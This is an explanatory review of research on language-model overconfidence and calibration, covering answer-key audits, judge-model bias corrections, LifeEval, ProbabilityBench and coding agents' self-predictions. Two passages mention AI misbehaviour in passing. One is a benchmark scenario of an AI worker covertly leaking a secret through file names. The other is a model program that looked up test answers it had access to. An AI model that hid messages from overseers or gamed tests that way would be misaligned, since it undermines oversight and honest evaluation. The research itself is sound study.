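Outside specialists first judged each question, its answer and its worked solution. Several models then tried each question eight times, and in-house experts made the decision. If a question's fault seemed repairable, two independent teams of experts each proposed a correction, and the in-house experts chose one or combined them. One revised question concerned a patient with complete paralysis of the nerve that controls most eye movements. The original key placed the damage in the reticular formation, a network of cells running through the brainstem. The corrected answer is the midbrain, which contains the nerve's nucleus.

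Zhai and colleagues then tested models on the original and corrected versions of the questions without pictures. They ran each question five times and measured calibration with the same root-mean-square error metric that the exam's makers used. The "revised questions" in the table are those where the correction changed the question or its answer, since changing only the worked solution doesn't affect the grade.

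| Model | Accuracy, full exam | Calibration error, full exam | Accuracy, revised questions | Calibration error, revised questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% → 47% | 40 → 32 points | 20% → 50% | 59 → 27 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 33% → 43% | 45 → 36 points | 14% → 52% | 63 → 28 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% → 39% | 55 → 46 points | 14% → 48% | 70 → 39 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 25% → 36% | 56 → 46 points | 8% → 47% | 70 → 28 points |
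| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% → 48% | 56 → 49 points | 19% → 49% | 74 → 45 points |
| Qwen3-Max | 30% → 38% | 66 → 57 points | 14% → 48% | 79 → 44 points |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 20% → 29% | 73 → 63 points | 8% → 43% | 83 → 47 points |

These results closely fit the formula for wrong keys. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38 points on the revised questions and by 10 points on the full exam, which implies that the revised questions make up about 26% of the exam. A 38-point correction on about a quarter of the questions should reduce the overconfidence gap by about 10 points, and GPT-5.2's calibration error fell by 9 points. For every model in the table, calibration error fell by about as much as accuracy rose, because the models' confidence barely changed.

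Correcting the exam's wrong keys and faulty questions removed between an eighth and a fifth of each model's calibration error. Errors in the 689 uncertain questions could account for more. If those questions make up 28% of the ones used here, all have faulty keys, and correcting them would raise accuracy on them by 38 points, GPT-5.2's error would fall by about 11 more points, to roughly 25, which is still more than half of the original 45. Some of the remaining error could come from selecting questions that models fail.

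The correction also offers a check on FutureHouse's estimate. Zhai and colleagues did not accept 73% of the exam's questions in the first stage. Among the biology and medicine questions they did not accept, they judged 38% of the answers invalid. If the 73% share also held for biology and medicine, about 28% of all answers in that category were invalid, almost exactly FutureHouse's figure. The two audits weren't fully independent, since both used AI models in their analysis and Zhai and colleagues knew of the earlier result.

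### Models among the correctors

Using models to check the exam could have biased the corrections. If the correctors paid attention to questions where models disagreed with the key, and then saw the models' answers, they may have changed some keys to match them. Measured accuracy would then rise and measured overconfidence would shrink, even where the original key was right.

Zhai and colleagues say that model answers were only supporting evidence and that experts made the final decisions. Their appendix describes a larger role for the models. In one prompt, a model receives the question, the existing answer and earlier model responses, and must write a corrected answer. Another prompt calls the model the "final adjudicator" and has it choose one of three proposed repairs or reject them all.

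The search for errors was also lopsided, because a wrong key is easier to notice when eight attempts by several strong models all contradict it than when the models repeat it because they learned the same falsehood as the question's author. Correcting keys that the models repeat would lower accuracy and widen the gap, so a search that misses them exaggerates the improvement.

The published figures show something that either explanation could produce. From the results for the full exam and the revised part, one can calculate accuracy on the questions that the team did not revise. It is about 48% for Gemini 3 Pro, 40% for GPT-5.2 and 24% for Grok 4.1 Fast. On the revised questions, after correction, the same models scored 49%, 52% and 43%. The weakest model thus did much better on the revised questions than on the rest, and the differences between models nearly disappeared. If the correctors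 had followed the models' most common answers, this is what one would expect. But it's also what the original filter would produce, because an easy question could enter the exam only if something was wrong with it. (The unrevised questions include the uncertain ones, whose remaining faults lower the scores on that side.)

One of the corrections published as an example shows how a disputed key could move toward the models' answers. The question is about speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects each token. To test the software, an engineer uses the same model for both jobs and asks what share of the drafts it should accept. The original key said less than 100%, because the two jobs use different computing routines that round numbers slightly differently. Zhai and colleagues changed it to exactly 100%, arguing that the original confused the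 hardware with the theory. They are right in theory, but an engineer who ran the test might well see less than 100%.

Mistakes of this kind would have to be common to overturn the main result. If a fifth of the revisions replaced a right answer with a popular wrong one, that would affect about 5% of the exam's questions and explain at most 5 of the 10 points GPT-5.2 gained in accuracy. Alibaba's own model, Qwen3-Max, gained 8 points, no more than its rivals, which gained between 8 and 12. A cleaner test would give a sample of the revised questions to specialists who hadn't seen the models' answers or either answer key.

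### Audits of an easier test

Key and grading errors matter less on ordinary tests, but even a handful can affect the results for a model that makes few mistakes. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 the same 100 general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA. A program graded the answers against a list of accepted names, and the researchers then read every answer it marked wrong.

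| | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers marked wrong | 14 | 12 |
| Actually right | 4 | 3 |
| Excluded as disputed | 1 | 1 |
| Mistakes left | 9 | 8 |
| Accuracy before the audit | 86% | 88% |
| Accuracy after the audit | 91% | 92% |

About a third of the apparent mistakes were therefore not clear mistakes. In one case the key was wrong, listing ten Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors, who won eight. In others, the program failed to match different forms of a name, such as "Hazell" and "James Hazell".

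These few corrections can change the conclusion about overconfidence. After the audit, DeepSeek Flash's stated confidences had an ECE of 2.9 points, so its overconfidence gap was at most 2.9 points in either direction. With the original grades, the same confidences would have shown overconfidence of roughly 2 to 8 points.

But the audit could only raise accuracy, because Meyer and colleagues inspected only the answers marked wrong. They would have missed any wrong answer that the program accepted by mistake or that matched a wrong key. A balanced audit would also include a random sample of the answers marked right.

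Regrading made no difference to ECE in a larger study that also used TriviaQA. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) checked the grades of 500 answers from Qwen3-14B. They read the 214 answers that didn't exactly match the reference answer or one of its listed variants, and changed two grades. The ECEs of three confidence measures were 3.6, 19.1 and 26.0 points both before and after regrading.

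This result shows that the grades were good, but it doesn't show that ECE is robust to bad ones. Changing one grade in 500 can move ECE by at most 0.2 percentage points. Here one correction changed a grade from wrong to right and the other changed a grade from right to wrong, so accuracy stayed the same.

The difference between the two audits probably comes from the grader. Xi and colleagues used a language model, which can recognise that two forms of a name refer to the same person. In a separate sample of 200 answers, simple text matching gave a different grade from the model on 19, and human reviewers agreed with the model on 18 of those. A study that grades by exact matching is therefore more likely to find false overconfidence than one that uses a capable model, even with the same questions and answer key.

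Khan and Misri (2026), in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon*, studied Laya, a small model that picks one of several options, such as the category of a customer's complaint. One language model wrote and labelled the 1,065 test items, and a second labelled them again. When Khan and Misri kept only the 1,028 items on which the labels agreed, average ECE across groups of questions fell from 14.3 points to 13.8.

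The small change is unsurprising because they removed only 3.5% of the items and had already dropped the most doubtful ones, on which two passes by the first model disagreed. Better labels can also raise ECE on some questions and lower it on others. Laya was overconfident by 22 points on questions with many options and underconfident by 5 points on those with three to five. A correction that raises measured accuracy therefore reduces calibration error in the first group and increases it in the second. Agreement between two language models doesn't prove that a label is right, because both may make the same mistake.

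### When a model does the grading

Open-ended answers usually need a judge model to mark them right or wrong, and judges can make serious errors. Meyer and colleagues asked DeepSeek Flash for 100 short claims about the lives of 20 people. Claude Sonnet 5 compared each claim with the person's Wikipedia article and marked 20 as contradicted. The researchers checked those 20 and rejected the verdict on 15.

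After the corrections, the articles supported 83 of the 88 claims they could settle, or 94%. Mean confidence in those claims was about 91%, so the model was slightly underconfident. With the judge's original verdicts, only 77% to 80% of the claims would have counted as true. The model would then have looked overconfident by roughly 11 to 14 points. (The true figure may be a little below 94%, since the researchers did not recheck the claims that the judge had accepted.)

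Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to correct for such errors with a formula that epidemiologists have used since 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. It requires two properties of the judge. Sensitivity, *q*₁, is the share of right answers that it marks right, and specificity, *q*₀, is the share of wrong answers that it marks wrong. If a model's true accuracy is *A*, the judge will mark as right a share

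*p* = *Aq*₁ + (1 − *A*)(1 − *q*₀).

Solving for *A* gives the correction:

*A* = (*p* + *q*₀ − 1) / (*q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1).

Lee and colleagues use the example of a judge with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, which means it rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones. The next table shows the results of applying that judge to perfectly calibrated models.

| True accuracy and mean confidence | Share marked right | Measured overconfidence gap |
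|---|---|---|
| 20% | 42% | −22 points |
| 50% | 60% | −10 points |
| 75% | 75% | 0 |
| 95% | 87% | +8 points |

A lenient judge therefore hides overconfidence on hard tests and creates it on easy ones, the reverse of the hard–easy effect. Suppose this judge marks 48% of a model's answers right and the model's mean confidence is 50%. The model looks almost perfectly calibrated, but its corrected accuracy is (0.48 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.7 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.18 / 0.6 = 30%, so its real overconfidence gap is 20 points.

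The correction uses human grades to estimate sensitivity and specificity, and these estimates are uncertain. If people grade 100 right and 100 wrong answers, the corrected accuracy in this example has a 95% margin of error of about 11 points, however many answers the judge grades. That is precise enough to detect a gap of 20 points but not one of 5. Lee and colleagues recommend a small pilot sample to find out which type of answer contributes more to the uncertainty. In this example the wrong answers contribute more, and having people grade 156 wrong and 44 right answers instead would reduce the margin to 9.5 points.

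### Judges that treat models differently

The denominator of the correction, *q*₀ + *q*₁ − 1, measures the judge's quality. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers equally often. Dividing by a small number magnifies any mistake in the estimates. In the example, the denominator is 0.6, so a 6-point error in the numerator becomes a 10-point error in the accuracy.

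Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how misleading it can be to measure a judge's errors once and apply the result to several models. He compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The judge, Mistral Large, had a quality of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's.

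| Method | Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | |
| Judge's grades, uncorrected | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with the same error rates for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++ | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made the estimate much worse, and the resulting interval excluded the true value. An error in measured accuracy changes the overconfidence gap by the same amount. If Gemma and Qwen had stated the same confidence, this correction would have made Gemma look 33 points more overconfident than Qwen, when it was actually 5 points less overconfident.

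Only PPI++ got the direction of the difference right. It starts from the human-graded accuracy on a sample of the model's own answers, then adjusts it by the difference between the judge's grades on the remaining answers and on that sample. When the judge is poor, the adjustment shrinks and the method relies mostly on the human grades. PPI++ still overstated Gemma's lead by 10 points. On mathematics questions, where the judge was better and the true difference was 0.3 points, PPI++ estimated −0.9 and the shared correction estimated −8.9.

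Fiedler recommends that researchers report the judge's quality separately for each model, with a confidence interval, and weaken their claims when that quality is low or differs between models. For studies of overconfidence, this means having people grade a sample of every model's answers. A single sample is not enough when one model writes in a style that the judge grades less accurately.

### Errors that depend on confidence

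If the judge makes different errors on confident and hesitant answers, the correction can give the right average accuracy and still misrepresent calibration. Xi and colleagues warn that even when the error rate is low, grading errors may still be related to the confidence being tested, since the grader and the confidence measure may both fail on obscure names or ambiguous questions.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, half at 90% confidence and half at 50%. The judge again accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones overall, but it accepts 60% of the wrong answers given at 90% confidence and only 10% of those given at 50%.

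| Stated confidence | True accuracy | Share marked right | Accuracy after the overall correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 78% | 80% |
| 50% | 40% | 42% | 20% |
| Mean: 70% | 50% | 60% | 50% |

The correction recovers the overall accuracy of 50% and the real overconfidence gap of 20 points, but its accuracy estimate at each confidence level is off by 20 points. The most confident answers, which people are least likely to check, look overconfident by 10 points when the real figure is 30. The correction also overstates discrimination even more than the judge's raw grades do. The true AUROC is 0.60, the raw grades give 0.69, and the corrected accuracies imply 0.80.

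Researchers can fix this by estimating the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately at each confidence level. This takes more human grading, especially of confident mistakes, which may be rare. If humans can grade only a small sample, researchers can correct the overconfidence gap but not the reliability diagram or AUROC.

Wrong answer keys can also cause grading errors that depend on confidence. On a test made of questions that models failed, the wrongly keyed questions are often ones that models answer correctly and with high confidence. Those answers are marked wrong, so discrimination looks worse than it is.

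### Questions on which people disagree

Some questions have no single right answer, and it would be a mistake to count them as errors in the answer key. In a common language test, the task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. If the first is "a man plays guitar on a stage" and the second is "a man is performing for an audience", some people will say the second follows, and others will say he might be rehearsing.

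Suppose 60% of people choose one label for a pair like this and 40% choose another. The measured confidence error then depends on how the test builder made the key:

- If one randomly chosen person supplied each key, a model that always picks the more common label will be right on 60% of such questions. If it states 95% confidence because it is sure which label is more common, it looks overconfident by 35 points.
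- If the key is the majority's label, the same answers are right every time. A model that states 60%, to reflect the division of opinion, now looks underconfident by 40 points.

Neither key is wrong. The models and the test builders have assigned probabilities to two different events, that a particular person would agree and that most people would. The prompt should specify which event is being predicted. The evaluation can also give each answer partial credit equal to the share of people who chose it, so that 60% confidence in a label chosen by 60% of people counts as calibrated.

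Researchers can't rely on a model's doubt to find such questions. In *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves*, Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025) compared disagreement among people with several measures of difficulty from 29 language models. The measures tended to rise together, but only weakly and not steadily. Measures of the models' uncertainty tracked human disagreement less well than measures of how often the models missed the reference label.

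This limits Zhai and colleagues' proposal to use low confidence to flag faulty exam questions. After they repaired badly worded questions, the models' mean confidence in their answers rose by 2 to 11 points. That average shift is useful evidence that wording matters, but it is too small to identify individual questions. Low confidence also can't flag a clear question that has a wrong key, because the model isn't shown the key.

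Many of the 689 uncertain questions in the corrected exam may be sound. Zhai and colleagues attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science, and classed questions in other fields as uncertain when they couldn't verify them. In engineering and the humanities, most of the questions they didn't accept at first were unverified rather than known to be wrong. Counting all the uncertain questions as key errors would exaggerate how much of the overconfidence comes from the exam.

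Excluding disputed questions is reasonable as long as the decision doesn't depend on how a model answered them. Meyer and colleagues excluded a question about the origin of French fries, which France and Belgium both claim, but they found it while reading answers marked wrong. A disputed question that both models had answered in line with the key would have stayed in the test and counted in their favour. Reviewers can avoid this bias by deciding which questions are disputed before they see any grades.

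## Tests in which the correct probability is known

If a model says that a fair die has a 30% chance of landing on six, its confidence is about 13 percentage points too high. Researchers can tell this without rolling the die, because the correct probability is one in six. Tests of AI models seldom have a known correct probability. Instead, a grader marks each answer right or wrong, and researchers infer the model's chance of success from many of these marks.

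Using a known probability removes several artifacts. The answer key can't be wrong, and accuracy has no sampling error because a one-in-six chance is scored as 17% rather than as a hit or a miss. Experimenters also set each question's difficulty, so luck can't move a question into the hard group, and a model with perfect self-knowledge would be no more overconfident on hard questions than on easy ones.

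Michael and colleagues built a test of this kind, LifeEval, and gave it to their eleven models alongside five ordinary question sets.

### The ordinary question sets

The table averages the published figures for all eleven models, which date from 2024 and 2025. The researchers registered their analysis in advance.

| Question set | Questions used | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence gap |
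|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science trivia) | 995 | 91% | 96% | −5 points |
| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 173 | 82% | 94% | −12 points |
| BoolQ (true/false trivia) | 2,503 | 92% | 82% | +10 points |
| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 86 | 84% | 59% | +25 points |
| HaluEval (judging a supplied answer) | 1,790 | 69% | 52% | +17 points |
| LifeEval (age at death) | 751 | 61% | 53% | +7 points |

The paper's overall averages are 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. Weighting the figures in the table by the number of questions gives 81% and 72%, but the gap is still 9 points. Weighting the six sets equally reduces the gap to 7 points.

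The models were underconfident on the two easiest sets and most overconfident on the logic puzzles, as the hard–easy effect predicts. But the sets differ in more than difficulty. In HaluEval, the model receives an answer, presented as its own, and states the probability that the answer is correct. The researchers made about half of the answers false, so "accuracy" is 52% regardless of the model's ability. The logic set shrank from 230 questions to 86 because the researchers kept only questions that every model had answered in a readable form. Its average also combines four models that got 95% to 97% of the puzzles right with seven that averaged 37% accuracy and 78% confidence.

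### One question from LifeEval

In LifeEval, the prompt gives a person's sex and current age. The model guesses the person's age at death, then states the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Widening the range makes the question easier without changing its subject or wording.

One example in the paper concerns an American man who has lived at least 25 years, with a range of five years. The sample reply guesses 78 and gives a confidence of 35%. To score it, the researchers add up the man's chances of dying at each age from 73 to 83:

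*p* = Σ (chance of living to age *i*) × (chance of dying at age *i*, having reached it).

According to the Social Security Administration's *Actuarial Life Table*, of 100,000 American males, 97,963 reach 25, 64,379 reach 73 and 35,557 reach 84. The true probability is therefore (64,379 − 35,557) / 97,963, or 29.4%, and the sample reply is overconfident by about 6 points.

The best guess for this man would have been 85, which had a 34.7% chance of being within five years. Michael and colleagues define difficulty as 100% minus the highest chance that any guess could have.

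| Range allowed | True probability for a guess of 78 | Best possible | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 8.1% | 9.9% | 90.1% |
| 5 years | 29.4% | 34.7% | 65.3% |
| 10 years | 54.7% | 58.8% | 41.2% |
| 20 years | 85.8% | 86.0% | 14.0% |

These probabilities are exact only if the life table is right for this man. It applies death rates from 2022 to the rest of his life, although rates will change over the next 60 years. The error is probably small, because even if he had a woman's death rates at every age, the best possible chance of guessing within one year would rise only from 9.9% to 11.7%.

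### Confidence that moves too little

On the hardest questions, with a range of one year, the models' stated confidence averaged 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%. On the easiest questions, with a range of 20 years, their stated confidence averaged 80.5%, and the true probability was 92.0%. From the hardest questions to the easiest, the true probability rose by 82 points, while stated confidence rose by 46.

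Models vary widely around these averages. The hard–easy coefficient in the next table is how many points the overconfidence gap grows for each one-point increase in difficulty. It is 0 for a model that always states the true probability and about 1 for a model that states the same confidence on every question.

| Model | Mean confidence | Mean true probability | ECE | Hard–easy coefficient | Confidences that are multiples of 5% |
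|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.4% | 53.8% | 2.5 points | 0.09 | 18% |
| o3 | 54.1% | 54.2% | 2.9 points | 0.19 | 70% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 57.2% | 54.4% | 3.1 points | 0.05 | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 53.1% | 54.5% | 4.0 points | 0.18 | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.8% | 54.0% | 6.3 points | 0.33 | 99% |
| **Reasoning models** | 53.5% | 54.2% | 3.7 points | 0.17 | 61% |
| GPT-4o | 59.8% | 54.5% | 8.5 points | 0.60 | 100% |
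| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.6% | 53.8% | 9.8 points | 0.19 | 49% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 63.7% | 53.3% | 12.4 points | 0.78 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.9% | 48.4% | 14.2 points | 0.94 | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 72.0% | 53.5% | 18.5 points | 0.87 | 99.5% |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 79.8% | 53.0% | 26.7 points | 1.00 | 100% |
| **Chat models** | 66.5% | 52.8% | 15.0 points | 0.73 | 91% |

Suppose the best possible chance of being right is 90% on one question and 10% on another. With the average coefficients, the gap between confidence and true probability is 59 points larger on the harder question for a chat model, and 13 points larger for a reasoning model. Claude Haiku 3's results are close to what a model would get by answering 80% every time. For the 25-year-old man and a range of one year, that would mean giving him an 80% chance of dying at one of three particular ages.

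Reasoning and chat models guessed lifespans almost equally well. GPT-4o's coefficient was more than three times as large as Claude Sonnet 3.7's, but both models had a mean true probability of 54.5%, so the difference comes from their confidences.

The low ECEs are also more informative on LifeEval than on an ordinary test, because LifeEval's noise floor is zero. With right-or-wrong grades, 751 questions and ten bins, the floor would be between 3 and 4 points, about the same as the reasoning models' average ECE.

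ECE and the hard–easy coefficient measure different faults. A model that always stated its average accuracy would have an ECE of zero but a coefficient of about 1. Llama 3.1 70B's ECE, for example, equals its overconfidence gap, so it must have been overconfident in every confidence bin. Yet its coefficient implies that it was about 12 points underconfident on questions with a best possible chance of 92%. Erev and his co-authors described the same pattern in people.

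### Is the effect an artifact?

Michael and colleagues write that the simplest explanation for the hard–easy effect is "a regression-to-the-mean artifact", caused by a noisy relationship between confidence and accuracy. Whether this explanation fits their own result depends on which kind of regression they mean.

LifeEval rules out an artifact caused by luck in the scores. The researchers calculated difficulty from the life table before any model answered, so a model's performance could not change it. Difficulty still enters the calculation twice, since it also largely determines the true probability that they subtract from confidence. But this does not create a false finding when neither difficulty nor the true probability contains luck, because a model with perfect knowledge would have a coefficient of zero for difficulty.

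If the phrase means that confidence follows the true probability only loosely, it describes the result correctly, but "artifact" is the wrong word, because someone who relied on a chat model's confidence on a one-year question would be badly misled, however carefully the researchers had measured that confidence.

The correlation between confidence and true probability averaged 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. Because the models' guesses were nearly as good as possible, the slope of confidence on true probability is roughly one minus the hard–easy coefficient, or 0.83 for the reasoning models and 0.27 for the chat models. The chat models' slope is well below their correlation, so their confidences must have varied much less than the true probabilities, in addition to tracking them loosely.

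Random noise in the confidences would produce only part of this, because it would average out at each level of difficulty except near the limits of the scale. Noise of 20 points would account for about 4 of the 25 points of overconfidence on the hardest questions and 5 of the 11.5 points of underconfidence on the easiest.

Round numbers explain even less. Claude Sonnet 3.7 gave a multiple of five 90% of the time and still had a coefficient of 0.18.

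Hidden difficulty would be a better excuse for a flat slope, but it doesn't apply to LifeEval. A trivia question may look easy and turn out to be hard, so it would be reasonable for a model to state a confidence close to its average accuracy. The LifeEval prompt includes the range, and even without death rates it is clear that a guess is much less likely to be within one year than within 20.

### What the reasoning models may have remembered

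The life table is public, so it may have been in the models' training data. Michael and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to check the written reasoning in 8,261 LifeEval responses for signs of this. It found strong evidence of specific figures from the table in 22% of the responses. The share was 71% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 72% for DeepSeek R1 and 50% for o3, the three models with the lowest ECEs.

The researchers argue that access to the table should raise both accuracy and confidence, so comparing the two is still valid. The comparison is valid, but access to the table changes what a good result means. A model that remembers the table can calculate the answer, as in the example above, without any particular insight into the limits of its knowledge.

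Memory can't explain the whole advantage of the reasoning models. Claude Sonnet 3.7 showed strong evidence of using the table in only one response out of 751, and on the 692 responses with no evidence at all its coefficient was 0.18, the same as before. GPT-4o's was 0.60 on 706 such responses. For the three models that used the table most, too few responses remain for a useful check. Only 36 of o3's showed no evidence, and its coefficient on those was 0.41 instead of 0.19. (A model may also know the table without quoting from it, so "no evidence" doesn't guarantee that it was working from general knowledge.)

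It is less clear whether reasoning itself causes the improvement. The researchers sorted models by how companies market them. Both Claude Sonnet models counted as reasoning models but solved fewer than half of the logic puzzles, while the other three reasoning models solved at least 95%. Gemini 2.5 Flash counted as a chat model but solved 97% and had a low coefficient on LifeEval. The groups also differed in age, size and training, and the study did not compare the same model with and without extended reasoning.

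### From lifespans to other questions

LifeEval covers one narrow subject. Nobody knows when a given man will die, so setting the right confidence requires knowing how much lifespans vary. Trivia questions have settled answers, so the model instead has to judge how reliable its own knowledge is. A model could do well at one task and badly at the other. In these results, o3 was almost perfectly calibrated on LifeEval but underconfident by 22 points on reading comprehension.

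There is some evidence that confidence also responds too little to difficulty on ordinary questions. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) found that GPT-4o's confidence on questions from MMLU and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, varied less with difficulty than people's did. Asking for confidence separately from the answer made GPT-4o's confidence vary more with difficulty, though still less than people's. The human data came from a 2008 psychology paper, so the people and the model answered different questions.

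A single confidence level also doesn't show which error a model is making. A model that states 80% confidence in a one-year range may overestimate how good its guess is, or underestimate how much lifespans vary. *Overconfidence in people and LLMs* (Moore, 2026) describes a study that would measure the second error directly. People and models would each give a full distribution of possible outcomes, and the average spread of these distributions would be compared with the spread of the true one. A narrower spread than the true one means excessive certainty, whatever the best guess is.

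### Invented worlds with exact probabilities

Life tables are a rare case in which the real world supplies good probabilities. In *ProbabilityBench*, Dai, Tang and colleagues (2026) instead invented three small worlds and wrote the rules themselves. In one, a committee accepts or rejects academic papers. In another, companies default on their debts. In the third, an AI worker may be leaking a secret letter, called the tag, through the file names of its reports.

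Each world has a list of hidden facts with known probabilities and a fixed rule that turns them into an outcome. The model reads a memo that reveals only some of the facts. The correct probability is the total probability of the hidden states that fit the memo and lead to the outcome, divided by the total probability of all hidden states that fit the memo.

The leaking worker is the simplest to calculate. Every file name contains 16 random letters. Half of the time, the worker replaces one of them with the tag, at a position that depends on the type of report. One memo describes an error report, for which the position is 13, and says that the tag is somewhere from a to h. The thirteenth letter is h. If the worker leaked the tag, the chance of an h there is 1/8, because the tag is equally likely to be any of the eight letters. If not, it is 1/26. The correct probability of a leak is therefore

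(1/8) / (1/8 + 1/26) = 26/34 = 76.5%.

A letter outside the range from a to h would have reduced it to zero.

Models have to infer these rules from other memos shown with their outcomes. The main comparison used 25 such examples and 16 models. Eight were ordinary language models, and eight were decision models, which return probabilities for a fixed set of outcomes without writing text. Each model judged 900 memos per world.

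Dai and colleagues score the reports with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability is from another. For a correct probability *p* and a report *q*, it is

*p* ln(*p*/*q*) + (1 − *p*) ln((1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*)).

The score is zero if the reported and correct probabilities are equal and positive whether the report is too high or too low, so it can't by itself show overconfidence. It penalises extreme reports more heavily. If the correct probability is 76.5%, a report of 95% scores 0.20 and a report of 58% scores 0.08, although both are 18.5 points off.

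OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra had the lowest average divergence in the paper-review world, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 had the lowest in the other two worlds. Decision models were much cheaper, and they accounted for 10 of the 14 cases in which no other model was both cheaper and more accurate.

A model can have a high divergence simply because it hasn't discovered where the worker hides the tag. Such a model is right to give 50% for every memo, since half of the reports contain a leak. It is calibrated, but its average divergence is 0.47 when the memos narrow the tag down to four letters, as in the main comparison.

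Ignorance can explain only a limited amount of divergence, however, because a calibrated model can't do worse on average than one that always reports the overall frequency. In the world of paper reviews, where the committee accepts 24.1% of papers, reporting 24.1% for every memo gives a divergence of about 0.36. GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model, scored 0.20 without examples but 0.41 with 50. At least some of its reports with 50 examples must therefore have been miscalibrated, although its results varied considerably between sets of examples. The decision model Jev improved from 0.25 to 0.20 over the same range.

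The published figures don't show whether Luna's reports were too extreme or simply too high or too low. Dai and colleagues could check with their existing data by plotting the reports against the correct probabilities. A slope below 1 would show the same weak response to difficulty that was seen in LifeEval, but in much newer models and on different subjects.

Researchers can also use exact probabilities to check the calibration measures. Dai and colleagues graded the correct probabilities against simulated outcomes as if a model had reported them, and the estimated error was above zero at every sample size they tried. They used multicalibration error, which is the largest error in any subgroup of cases, so random variation is more likely to raise it. To allow for this, *TypedBench* (Sharma, Duncan and colleagues, 2026), another test of decision models, reports each model's calibration error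 relative to the noise floor.

Knowing the correct probabilities can also reveal overconfidence that an ordinary test would miss. In another experiment, Luna wrote programs to predict the outcomes, in some runs with access to the test answers. One program for the debt world looked up each answer and reported 99% confidence in it. It matched every recorded outcome, so it seemed underconfident by 1 percentage point. But its expected accuracy under the correct probabilities was 96.1%, so it was overconfident by about 3 points.

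## Coding agents that predict their own success

A coding agent is a language model with tools for reading files, running commands and changing code over many steps. If agents could predict their own failures, programmers would know which tasks to do themselves and which results to check. Two studies found that agents predict success much too often. Chance, the choice of tasks or faulty grading could have exaggerated that finding.

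### Estimates before, during and after the work

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark built from the history of real software projects. In each task, an agent reads a description of a bug or missing feature and writes a patch, a set of changes to the code. The patch passes if it satisfies the project's tests, which the agent can't see.

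The researchers ran GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on the tasks. For each model, they had other agents built on that model estimate the chance of success. One gave its estimate before any work began, from the task description and a read-only view of the code. A second gave estimates as it followed the work. A third reviewed the finished patch, and a fourth did so with instructions to look for bugs first. None of these agents had written the patch, so the study measured a model's confidence in the work of a copy of itself.

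| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches that passed | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Mean estimate in the ordinary review | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Gap before the work | +35 points | +77 points | +37 points |
| Gap three quarters of the way through | +12 points | +45 points | −10 points |
| Gap in the ordinary review | +38 points | +55 points | +34 points |
| Gap in the bug-finding review | +26 points | +40 points | +20 points |

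According to the paper's abstract, all results show overconfidence, but Claude's mid-task estimates are an exception. They averaged 58% a quarter of the way through and 17% at three quarters, which was 10 points below its pass rate. Chance could explain the 10-point gap but not the 41-point fall. The fall was slightly larger on tasks that Claude went on to pass (46 points) than on tasks it failed (38), so it did not come from Claude detecting which attempts were going badly.

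### Short programs, contracts and longer tasks

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) describes three experiments. The first used 1,140 short Python tasks from the BigCodeBench benchmark. Llama, GPT and Claude models estimated their chance of solving each task in one attempt, and the prompt warned them that failing after predicting success would be a very serious mistake. The researchers turned off extended reasoning so that the models couldn't solve a task before giving an estimate.

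Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at telling which tasks they could solve. More capable Claude models were less overconfident and seemed better at making this distinction, but the Llama and GPT models showed no such trend.

In the second experiment, a model saw nine tasks in a row and could accept or decline each one. A correct solution earned $1, a wrong one cost $1, and the model learned the result of every task it accepted. It could solve half of the tasks, so accepting all of them would earn nothing on average. After eight rounds, every model still predicted success more than half the time. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept about half the tasks and made a profit, although it got no better at distinguishing the tasks it could solve from those it couldn't. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and roughly broke even.

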